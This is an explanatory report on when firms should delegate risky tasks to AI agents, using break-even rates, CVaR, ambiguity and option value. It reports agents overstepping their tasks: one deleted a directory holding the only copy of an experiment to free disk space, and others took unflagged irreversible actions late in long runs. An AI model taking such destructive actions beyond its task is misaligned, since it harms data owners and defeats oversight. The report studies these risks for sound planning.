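# The economics of delegating tasks with rare but severe losses to AI agents

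## What does it mean to hand a risky task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, so it can change things outside the conversation. A chatbot asked about a full server disk gives advice, while an agent with access to the server can delete files to free space. Companies use agents to edit code, update databases, answer customers and move money, and most of the time this saves staff some work. Occasionally an agent destroys data or pays the wrong account, and one such accident can cost more than the company gained from thousands of successful tasks. Whether delegation pays depends on whether the savings outweigh the losses from accidents. Those losses are hard to estimate because accidents are so rare that a firm may have no data of its own on them.

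### Tools and permissions

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes how a control program, called the harness, runs the agent in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and a record of its actions so far and their results. The model then either names the next tool to use or ends the task. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end. Some tools only gather information, such as by reading an email. Others have side effects, such as making a bank transfer, and these are the ones that can cost money.

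*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, uses an expenses claim as its example. The agent transcribes each receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. Without tools, the same model could still read the receipts but could not submit the claim.

Permissions are the rules that determine which tools an agent can use, on which systems, and whether a person has to approve first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls everything an agent can reach this way its *action space*. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, distinguishes this from autonomy. An agent's tools determine what it can do, and its configuration determines how much of that it does without asking. The firm controls both, which matters because it usually can't control the model. The Australian Signals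 Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, treats an agent's privileges as directly determining the risk it can introduce.

When an AI model only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it. That person may be tired or too trusting, but they could still notice that an account number looks wrong. When an agent acts alone, nobody has that chance before the action takes effect. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, describe this as a move from recommending to operating, and conclude that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. Knowing which model a firm uses is therefore of little help in estimating how much the firm could lose.

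Most agent actions are fairly low-risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made by customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo the effect at a cost that was small relative to the damage, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude made these classifications, the data came from only one provider, and Anthropic could see little of what its customers had built around the model. A run can also include many tool calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a fifth of thirty-call runs would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of runs is likely lower, though still above 0.8%. However, Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm.

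### Failing a task and causing a severe loss

A task failure is a run that does not deliver the wanted result, while a severe loss is damage many times larger than what a normal run saves. An agent that rarely fails at its tasks can still cause a severe loss, so a high success rate does not show that it is safe.

Many failures are harmless because the agent can simply try again. If tests reject an agent's patch, it can write another for a few cents. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economists' account of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) count this as one of the attractions of agents, because an agent can keep trying until it succeeds when each attempt costs almost nothing. An agent that failed half its runs could still be good value, provided the failures were visible and harmless.

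An AI agent can complete its task and cause a severe loss in the same run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on benchmarks for software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project, cleared the largest directory it could find, and finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Across all the runs, a safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required and 75% of which were irreversible. This count is uncertain because the judges were two language models, which disagreed enough for the researchers to treat prevalence as a range. A count from benchmark tasks also doesn't measure how often firms lose data. Mistakes can also be harmless.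 In the same data, coding agents went on to solve 72% of tasks after a first wrong step, largely because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem.

An AI agent can cause harm without any bad intent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the last step, where the agent turns a reasonable plan into a concrete command. For example, an agent may plan to pay a supplier but enter the wrong account in the payment command.

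*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes average success rates for counting a formatting error the same as a deleted file. The paper scores safety separately, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. It leaves this score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still have a fairly good average.

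Large, rare losses are the difficult ones, because a firm can go a long time without seeing one and take that as evidence of safety. Small, rare losses hardly matter. Frequent small losses show up in the monthly accounts, where a manager can compare them with the savings, and frequent large losses quickly end the pilot project.

### Expected loss and the worst 5%

Expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over every possible loss. For a single kind of loss with chance *p* and size *L*, it is *p* × *L*.

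Two hypothetical tasks each have 100 equally likely outcomes. On the first task, 20 of the outcomes cost $50 each and the rest cost nothing. On the second, one outcome costs $1,000 and the rest cost nothing. The expected loss is $10 per run for both. A firm that ran each task a million times would be right to look only at expected loss and treat the two alike, but a firm that could not survive a few $1,000 losses would have reason to treat them differently.

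CVaR95 (conditional value at risk at the 95% level) reflects that difference by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of outcomes. On the first task, the five worst outcomes each cost $50, so CVaR95 is $50. On the second, one costs $1,000 and the other four cost nothing, so CVaR95 is $200. The older measure, value at risk, is the loss at the 95th percentile, which is zero for the second task because 99 outcomes in 100 cost nothing. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) worked out CVaR for discrete losses like these. Xu and colleagues apply it to losses from agents.

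CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. If fewer than one run in twenty causes a loss, that 5% includes every loss, and the other runs in it have zero loss. CVaR95 per run is then twenty times the expected loss and adds no information beyond it. The measure becomes useful over a longer period, such as a year, in which severe losses can accumulate.

### The running example

Imagine a firm that delegates 10,000 maintenance tickets a year to an AI agent. The agent restarts services, frees disk space, applies patches, and corrects database records. Each ticket takes one run. A run saves $50 on average, after subtracting the cost of the agent and of tickets that go back to staff. A severe loss, such as a wiped production database, costs $500,000 and happens once in 50,000 runs. All these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

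In a year without a severe loss, the firm saves 10,000 × $50 = $500,000. The expected loss is $500,000 ÷ 50,000 = $10 per run, or $100,000 a year, which leaves an expected gain of $400,000. But no actual year produces a gain of $400,000. If each run has the same small, independent chance of a severe loss, the years divide up as follows:

| Severe losses in the year | Chance | Savings minus severe losses |
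|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | $500,000 |
| One | 16.4% | $0 |
| Two | 1.6% | −$500,000 |
| Three or more | 0.1% | −$1,000,000 or worse |

More than four years in five have no severe loss. The worst 5% of years include all those with two or more severe losses (1.8% of years), and the rest have one. These worst years average about 1.37 severe losses, so CVaR95, the average loss across them, is roughly $687,000 a year, nearly seven times the expected loss. It takes a separate calculation to find how rare the severe loss must be for delegation to break even, and a real firm would find the once-in-50,000 figure the hardest input to supply.

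### How an agent differs from an employee or a contractor

Firms have always handed risky work to others. Economists call the party that delegates the principal. The delegate has its own interests and works partly out of the principal's sight. Drawing on the legal literature, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the principal gains a specialist's service and free time, but becomes vulnerable wherever it cannot easily observe how the delegate uses its discretion. Human delegates cause severe losses too. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis recalls Nick Leeson, who effectively controlled both the trading and the back office at one operation of Barings Bank, and whose concealed losses brought down the 230-year-old bank in 1995. An AI agent should therefore be compared with a person who also has some chance of ruining the firm.

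Nobody can fine an AI agent, or usefully dismiss it, as they could a person. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that sanctions deter people before anything goes wrong, because employees know that what they do today affects what they may do later. An agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, but this affects only later runs and did not deter the failure itself. People also face legal liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that human agents remain liable for their own wrongs even when the principal is liable as well. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) treats that exposure as a reason for human agents to take care, and observes that with AI the ultimate principal is always a human,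 who may have to answer for what the agent does. Even a penalty aimed at the software itself would be hard to enforce. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent could return as a clone with new credentials, whereas people cannot easily shed their identity.

The lack of a threat of punishment probably matters less than it first appears. Few employees could repay $500,000, and fear of dismissal works better against theft and laziness than against honest mistakes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also say in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though training can leave a system pursuing something other than what its designers meant. The firm therefore has to use permissions and checks to do in advance some of what the prospect of punishment does for people. DeBardeleben accepts that liability gives firms a reason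 to do so, but warns that it takes effect mainly after a loss unless the firm builds it into the controls beforehand.

Speed and copying seem to matter more. Spinellis observes that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one. A small misunderstanding can therefore become thousands of consistent errors before anyone looks. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions also share most of their blind spots, whereas those of ten technicians would differ. The model's supplier may also change its behaviour without telling the firm.

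Shared faults can make the running example riskier without changing the expected loss. Suppose that severe losses came only from a faulty model update, which happens one year in fifty and causes ten of them. The expected loss is still $100,000 a year, but the worst 5% of years includes every faulty-update year, at $5 million each, so CVaR95 rises from $687,000 to $2 million. The firm would also see no severe losses in 98% of years instead of 82%, so the more dangerous arrangement would look safer most of the time.

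### The three choices

For each kind of task, a firm can let the agent act alone, require a person's approval first, or keep the task with people. The firm's delegation line is the boundary it sets between these options. Ordinary products already offer this choice. Anthropic, for example, lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

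The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before any high-impact step. It says the system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, never the agent. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than many firms would like. The firm in the running example might let its agent restart a stuck service without approval, have an engineer approve any change to a production database, and leave the deletion of backups to staff. A single ticket can involve all of these, so the firm often has to decide what the agent may do at each step of a job.

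## How rare must a severe loss be for delegation to pay?

A firm that cares only about its average result should delegate a task when each run saves more than the expected loss per run. In the running example, a run saves $50 and a severe loss costs $500,000, so delegation pays if the loss happens less than once in 10,000 runs. That limit is higher if the firm's staff cause accidents too, and lower if the firm has too little capital to absorb a severe loss. The limit is less useful to a firm that knows only roughly how often its agent causes severe losses.

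### The break-even rate

Let *s* be the average saving per run, *L* the size of a severe loss, and *p* its chance per run. The expected gain from delegating one run is *s* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is below the break-even rate, *s*/*L*. With a $50 saving and a $500,000 loss, the break-even rate is 1 in 10,000. The firm gains an average of $40 per run if the chance of a severe loss is 1 in 50,000, but loses an average of $50 if it is 1 in 5,000.

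Weather forecasters use the same rule. A grower can pay *C* to protect a crop from frost or risk losing *L*, and should pay when the chance of frost is above *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat this as the standard case in deciding when to issue a warning. Keeping a ticket with staff is a similar precaution, since the firm gives up $50 to avoid a small chance of losing $500,000.

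*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a break-even rule for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. The agent's failure rate can exceed the assistant's by at most the value of the time and effort it saves, divided by the average cost of a failure. The paper concludes that a few very costly failures favour moving to agents earlier, but this follows only if the agent is more expensive and more reliable than the assistant. If the agent is cheaper and fails more often, costly failures favour the assistant. For example, an agent that saves $50 per run but fails in one more run per hundred is worth using only if a failure costs less than $5,000 on average.

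The savings should be net of what the firm spends to make the agent safer. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The loss should include every cost to the firm, such as repairs, refunds and lost customers. Reducing the loss helps as much as making accidents rarer. If tested backups cut the cost of a wiped database to $50,000, the firm could tolerate one wipe in 1,000 runs.

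A break-even rate leaves out harm to other people that the firm does not have to pay for, so it is not a safety standard. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If each run saved $50, a firm would break even at one loss per billion runs only if that loss were $50 billion.

### Accidents caused by staff

The calculation so far assumes that staff never wipe a database. If they do so with chance *h* per ticket, keeping the work with them has an expected loss of *hL* per ticket, and delegation pays when *p* is below *h* + *s*/*L*. If staff cause the same $500,000 loss once in 40,000 tickets, the limit on *p* becomes 0.000025 + 0.0001 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

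Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build this comparison into a model of a whole organisation. They add the cost of risk to the ordinary costs of both the employee and the AI system, and the firm replaces the employee only if the AI system's total is lower. They also assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of employees does with skill. The correction above doesn't depend on that assumption, because it compares one agent with one group of staff on the same tickets.

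With these numbers, the agent is slightly safer than the staff it replaces, with an expected loss of $10 per ticket compared with their $12.50. The firm therefore gains $52.50 per ticket by delegating, or $525,000 a year. If we ignored accidents by staff, we would estimate the gain at only $400,000 a year.

A firm should be careful about claiming this correction. Staff who wipe a database once in 40,000 tickets do it about once every four years in a firm of this size, which is too rarely for the firm to estimate the rate reliably from its own records. Accidents by staff may also be less severe, because a person working slowly could notice the mistake halfway through. If a typical accident by staff cost $100,000, the correction would be worth only $2.50 per ticket, and the limit would be about 1 in 9,500.

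### From one run to a year

A loss that is very unlikely in any one run can be likely over a year. The chance of at least one severe loss in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the firm's 10,000 runs a year, this gives:

| Chance of a severe loss per run | Expected gain per year | Chance of at least one severe loss in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $400,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0 | 63% |
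| 1 in 5,000 | −$500,000 | 86% |

The programme in the last row loses an average of $500,000 a year. But in about 14% of years it has no accident and shows the same $500,000 saving as the good programme. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, most years bring only savings, so a manager could easily forget the $100,000 a year in expected losses.

Now suppose the firm delegates 100,000 tickets a year at the original rate of 1 in 50,000. It saves $5 million and expects two severe losses, which cost $1 million in total. The chance of at least one is 86%, so most years include one. Even so, the larger programme is much less likely to lose money. It would need eleven severe losses in a year to outweigh the savings. That would happen in roughly one year in 120,000 if the losses were independent, but far more often if one faulty model update could cause a dozen of them. The smaller programme ends nearly 2% of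 years with a net loss, yet a firm that judged the two by whether they had ever had an accident would wrongly prefer it.

### Firms that cannot absorb the loss

The break-even rate treats a $500,000 loss as 10,000 times as bad as missing a $50 saving. That is reasonable for a large company, but not for one that the loss would nearly bankrupt. The course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* point out that the forecasters' rule has this weakness, because a small chance of catastrophe may not justify a precaution on cost alone, even though the event would ruin the client.

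Economists represent such caution with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is. A common choice is the natural logarithm of the firm's capital. A given percentage change then matters equally at any level of capital, and halving capital is as bad as doubling it is good.

Let the firm start with capital *W* and, for simplicity, assume again that staff never cause the loss. If the firm keeps the ticket with staff, it still has *W* afterwards. If it delegates, it ends with *W* + *s* when nothing goes wrong and *W* + *s* − *L* after a severe loss. The firm is indifferent when the expected utilities are equal:

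(1 − *p*) × ln(*W* + *s*) + *p* × ln(*W* + *s* − *L*) = ln(*W*)

Solving for *p* gives the highest chance of loss that the firm should accept:

*p* = ln((*W* + *s*) ÷ *W*) ÷ ln((*W* + *s*) ÷ (*W* + *s* − *L*))

For a firm with $600,000, the numerator is the utility of one more $50 saving, ln(600,050 ÷ 600,000), or about 0.0000833. The denominator is the utility lost when five-sixths of the capital disappears, ln(600,050 ÷ 100,050), or about 1.791. Dividing them gives 0.0000465, or about 1 in 21,500. The firm therefore needs about 21,500 savings to make up for one loss, compared with 10,000 for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

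| Capital | Highest acceptable chance of a severe loss per run |
|---|---|
| $510,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $600,000 | 1 in 21,500 |
| $1 million | 1 in 13,900 |
| $5 million | 1 in 10,500 |
| $50 million | 1 in 10,050 |

Caution matters a great deal when the loss would take most of the firm's capital, but hardly at all when it would take 1%. The agent in the running example, which causes the loss once in 50,000 tickets, is safe enough to use even for the firm with $510,000. Accidents by staff raise the acceptable loss rate here too. If staff cause the same loss once in 40,000 tickets, the firm with $600,000 can accept an agent that causes it about once in 14,000.

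These figures depend on using logarithmic utility, which is a convention. Using the square root of capital instead, which represents milder caution, would give the $600,000 firm a limit of about 1 in 14,200 without the correction for staff. The calculation also assumes that the firm decides one run at a time and can stop after a loss. If it instead commits to a full year of 10,000 runs, there is a 0.1% chance of three or more severe losses, which would leave it insolvent. Logarithmic utility treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so a firm using it would reject the commitment. Real owners are rarely that cautious, partly because limited liability caps what they can lose.

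### When the firm knows only a range

Suppose the firm's engineers can say only that the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000. At the low end, delegation gains $45 per run, and at the high end it loses $50. Economists call uncertainty about probabilities ambiguity. It can remain even with plenty of data. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give the example of a 70-year-old smoker whose estimated ten-year risk of heart disease ranged from 25% to 53% across five medical institutions.

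One response is for the firm to give each possible rate a weight and use the weighted average as if it were the known rate. The usual argument for this comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had a single set of probabilities. Averaging also gives the firm a clear way to learn, by updating the weights after each new batch of runs.

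Savage's result does not tell the firm which weights to use, and this matters a lot here. A firm with no idea where in the range the true rate lies might spread the weight evenly, but there are several ways to do that:

| What the firm spreads evenly | Average rate | Expected gain per run |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a loss per run | 1 in 9,500 | −$2.50 |
| The logarithm of that chance | 1 in 15,800 | $18 |
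| The number of runs per loss | 1 in 31,700 | $34 |

The engineers would not delegate under the first method but would under the other two, although they have the same information in all three cases. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that most real problems offer too much information to treat every possibility as equally likely but too little to pick out one probability, and that admitting ignorance can then be more rational than acting on an arbitrary number.

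*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a rule that doesn't require weighting the possible probabilities. The decision maker works out each option's expected utility under every probability considered possible and judges the option by the lowest result. For a firm that is otherwise indifferent to risk, delegation is then worth −$50 per run and keeping the ticket with staff is worth zero, so the firm does not delegate. It would delegate only if it could bring the pessimistic end of the range below 1 in 10,000, and learning that the optimistic end was 1 in a million would not change its decision.

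This rule fits a well-known pattern in how people choose. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to pick, and no single probability for the second urn can explain that. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for this preference by relaxing a standard consistency condition, which says that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option should not change the preference. They require this only when the third option's prospects do not depend on the unknown facts. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture can act as a hedge.

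Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the worst-case rule can seem "almost paranoid", as if the probabilities were chosen to harm the decision maker. They argue that the set of probabilities need not include every rate the firm cannot rule out, and that a less cautious firm can use a narrower set. If the firm considered only rates up to 1 in 12,000, it could delegate under the worst-case rule. But narrowing the set loses much of the rule's advantage, because the decision then depends on where the firm sets the upper limit, which may be as arbitrary as a set of weights.

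Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that aversion to ambiguity leads to strange behaviour when decisions come in sequence. In one of their examples, a person decides whether to spend money they can't get back, receives some news, then makes a second choice. The spending affects neither the news nor the payoffs of the second choice, yet a person who dislikes ambiguity and sticks to their original plan chooses differently depending on whether they spent the money. Such people may also prefer not to receive free information. Both are serious faults in a firm that has to decide each year, with new evidence, whether to keep its agent.

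Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid the urn with unknown odds out of a habit that works well in ordinary life, where somebody may have rigged the odds. That explanation gives a firm a practical reason to consider where a range comes from. Assuming something near the worst end is sensible if the range comes from a supplier that chose which test results to publish. The case for doing so is weaker if the range comes from the firm's own logs, since nobody has picked that data to make the agent look good.

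One intermediate rule that Gilboa and Marinacci survey takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected results. Under this rule, the firm would delegate if it put less than about 47% of the weight on the worst result.

For a firm that could easily absorb the loss, averaging across the range of possible loss rates seems the better approach, provided the firm tries more than one set of weights. If the answer changes with the weights, as it does here, the firm does not yet know enough to decide on these grounds, and waiting for more evidence may have some value. A firm with little capital has more reason to look at the highest rate in the range, because the true rate applies to every run. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average rate is about 1 in 9,500, but the chance of three or more severe losses in a year is 16%, compared with 9% if the firm knew that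 the rate was 1 in 9,500.

### Why a higher success rate does not settle the decision

Suppliers usually advertise how often an agent completes its tasks. A higher completion rate affects *s* because fewer tickets go back to staff, but whether delegation pays also depends on *p*. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm. In its model, more automation raises the probability that a failure causes harm, while human oversight lowers it at a cost.

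Suppose the agent in the running example completes 80% of its tickets, and one in 10,000 of its failed runs causes a severe loss. If successful runs never cause one, the severe-loss rate is 1 in 50,000 runs, as before. A rival agent completes 95% of its tickets but has wider permissions, and one in 250 of its failed runs causes a severe loss, which makes its rate 1 in 5,000 runs. If savings rise in proportion to the success rate, the rival saves about $59 per run instead of $50, but its expected loss is $100 per run instead of $10. Even a perfect success rate would raise the saving only to $62.50.

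The persistence that helps an agent finish a task can also lead to a severe loss. Rahman and colleagues found that many of the unsafe actions in their data came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going. In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk. An agent that stopped and asked for help would have scored worse on some of those tasks but done less damage.

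Some ways of raising the success rate also multiply the risk of a severe loss. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several attempts at a task. With five attempts per task, this raised success on a benchmark of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method is good when each attempt runs on a separate copy of the system. But if the firm made five attempts at every ticket on its live database, each attempt could cause a severe loss, and the rate would rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000 per ticket. That increase would cancel the entire expected gain, apart from what the extra successes add.

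More capable agents are often safer too, so a high success rate is still some evidence that an agent is safe. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, the most capable model from each provider was also the best at following the rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. But each agent attempted only 26 tasks, five times each under normal conditions. An agent that caused a severe loss once in 10,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of completing those 130 runs without one.

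## What changes when a loss cannot be undone?

If a firm could reverse every mistake cheaply, it could delegate first and find out later how good its agent was. When damage is permanent, it may be worth learning about the agent before giving it access to anything valuable. The firm can also pay to make some damage reversible, for example by keeping backups, and this may be worth more than knowing exactly how often the agent fails. Leaked data, sent payments and physical injuries are much harder to reverse, so the firm has to guard against them by limiting what the agent can do.

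### Why it can pay to learn first

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in the 1970s, while studying land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) models a planner who can develop a tract of land now or decide later. Development is permanent, and its environmental costs are uncertain. If the planner will know more later, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both options open. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in a paper published that year.

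Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to firms' spending on equipment, staff and new products. Fisher's 1997 paper *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first year's sales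 would be worth more than the chance to avoid a bad investment.

The firm with the maintenance tickets faces a similar choice. Suppose its agent is equally likely to be a bad one that causes a severe loss once in 5,000 runs or a good one that causes a severe loss once in 100,000. Over 10,000 runs a year, the firm would lose an average of $500,000 with the bad agent and gain an average of $450,000 with the good one, so delegating immediately would lose it an average of $25,000 a year. If the firm could first learn which agent it had, it would delegate only to the good one. It would then have a 50% chance of gaining $450,000 a year and a 50% chance of gaining nothing, which averages $225,000 a year before the cost of learning.

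If *V* is the expected yearly gain from delegating to a particular agent, the value of learning first is:

average of max(*V*, 0) − max(average of *V*, 0)

The first term is what the firm gets by choosing after learning, and the second is what it gets by choosing beforehand. Here the value is $225,000 − $0. If the agent were 80% likely to be the good one, the value would fall to $360,000 − $260,000 = $100,000, because the firm would delegate anyway and learning would help only if the agent turned out to be bad. If the firm knew that the rate was the average of the two, about 1 in 9,500, delegating would still lose $25,000 a year, but there would be nothing to learn.

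None of this depends on a dislike of risk, as Fisher points out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that the chance to learn never makes waiting less attractive, but that taking an irreversible action at once can still be the better choice.

### Stopping after the first loss

In the land model, the planner can't reverse the decision. A firm that delegates today's tickets can stop tomorrow, though it can't undo the damage from runs already made. Because the firm keeps much of the flexibility that the planner gives up, the classic argument for waiting is weaker for delegation than for land. How much weaker depends on how the firm learns.

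Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that is independent of the risky action from learning that requires it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. If acting is the only way to learn, the case for taking at least some action is stronger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this to society as a whole. If harms come to light only through real use and society can reverse adoption, even a mildly pessimistic planner may want to adopt AI to learn about them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption instead. Gans traces the disagreement to their assumption that society learns about the harms over time, whether or not anyone uses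 the technology.

The firm can learn by acting if it delegates at once and returns the tickets to staff after the first severe loss. Over one year, the average results are:

| Policy | Good agent | Bad agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate all year | $450,000 | −$500,000 | −$25,000 |
| Delegate until the first severe loss | $428,000 | −$216,000 | $106,000 |
| Learn first, then delegate only to the good agent | $450,000 | $0 | $225,000 |

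Being able to stop delegating turns an average loss of $25,000 into a gain of $106,000, even though the firm would wrongly drop the good agent in nearly 10% of years. Learning which agent it has before delegating is worth another $119,000. Based on the first year's results alone, the firm should pay no more than that for a trial that identifies the agent perfectly. A free trial that delayed delegation would be worthwhile only if it took less than about six months.

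Stopping helps only if the firm survives the first loss and notices it. A firm with less than $500,000 could be out of business before it could stop, so the classic argument for waiting applies to it almost in full. Some damage also goes unnoticed, at least at first. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether the user had noticed the harm, about 10% of users found out only later and 8% never did. And if a faulty model update caused ten losses at once, the firm would have no time to stop after the first.

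Returning the work to staff may also be difficult. A firm that has dismissed the engineers who handled its tickets is closer to the irreversible case in Gans's model, where it is better to start on a smaller scale. The firm can't recover the cost of integrating an agent with its systems either. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models firms that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress in AI can make waiting more attractive, because a system installed today may capture only part of the later improvement. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

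### Trials that put nothing at risk

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without touching the real system, and it can be reset quickly. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for agents, reports that restoring an ordinary disk snapshot takes between 10 milliseconds and one second. The firm can therefore let its agent wipe a copied database as often as needed, although confirming a very low loss rate would take very many runs.

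The trial is informative only if the sandbox resembles the real system in the ways that matter. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, for example to system files or personal documents. An agent that tends to search too widely could pass every trial in a sandbox that held only the project, because there would be nothing outside the project to harm.

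The means of recovery can also differ between browsers. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A firm that ran its trial in Chromium could wrongly conclude that closing a tab is harmless.

If these gaps mean the trial catches the bad agent only half the time, the trial's value falls from $225,000 to $100,000 a year. That is slightly less than the firm would get by delegating at once and stopping after the first loss. Running the trial and also stopping after any first loss would be worth more, about $160,000.

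Another way to learn is to run the agent beside an engineer. The agent receives real tickets and writes down the commands it would use, while the engineer does the work. In a read-only trial, the agent can also inspect the real system but can't change it. These trials avoid relying on an unrealistic copy, but they don't show how the agent responds to the results of its own actions. If an agent's first command never takes effect, the trial may never reach the later stages of a long run, where many of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' data occurred. A read-only agent with internet access could still leak what it reads.

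Once an agent has passed testing, the firm can start it on databases whose loss would do little harm. The firm risks less this way than by exposing the production database, and it learns a good deal if the agent behaves similarly on both.

### Buying reversibility

The firm can make losses smaller instead of learning more about its agent. Smaller losses raise the break-even rate. If a backup cuts the cost of a wiped database from $500,000 to $20,000, the break-even rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Even the bad agent's rate is then well below break-even. The bad agent gains the firm $460,000 a year and the good agent gains it $498,000, for an average of $479,000 before the cost of the backup. Because both agents are now worth using, the firm no longer needs to find out which one it has. It should be willing to pay up to $254,000 a year more for the backup than for a perfect trial.

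A backup rarely reduces the loss to zero. Waghmare and Sufi say a system can be restored exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Restoring a backup can also destroy work done since. In their tests on files, restoring a saved copy always erased a later edit by someone else. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. If the firm restored last night's database, it would lose today's orders unless staff entered them again. The firm also has to keep the backup where the agent can't delete it.

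Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype that copies the agent's workspace before each risky command. This added about 1.8 seconds to a software installation that otherwise took 4.7 seconds. The prototype restores the copy if the command reports an error and otherwise deletes it, so if a command deleted the wrong directory without an error, there would be no copy to restore. Delayed deletion solves that problem by keeping deleted files for, say, 30 days, but the disk stays full in the meantime, which defeats the purpose of a ticket to free disk space.

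Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this and also shows the agent what each command changed. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual 99% success rate and interrupted the user less often. Staging requires someone to review the result and covers only changes to files.

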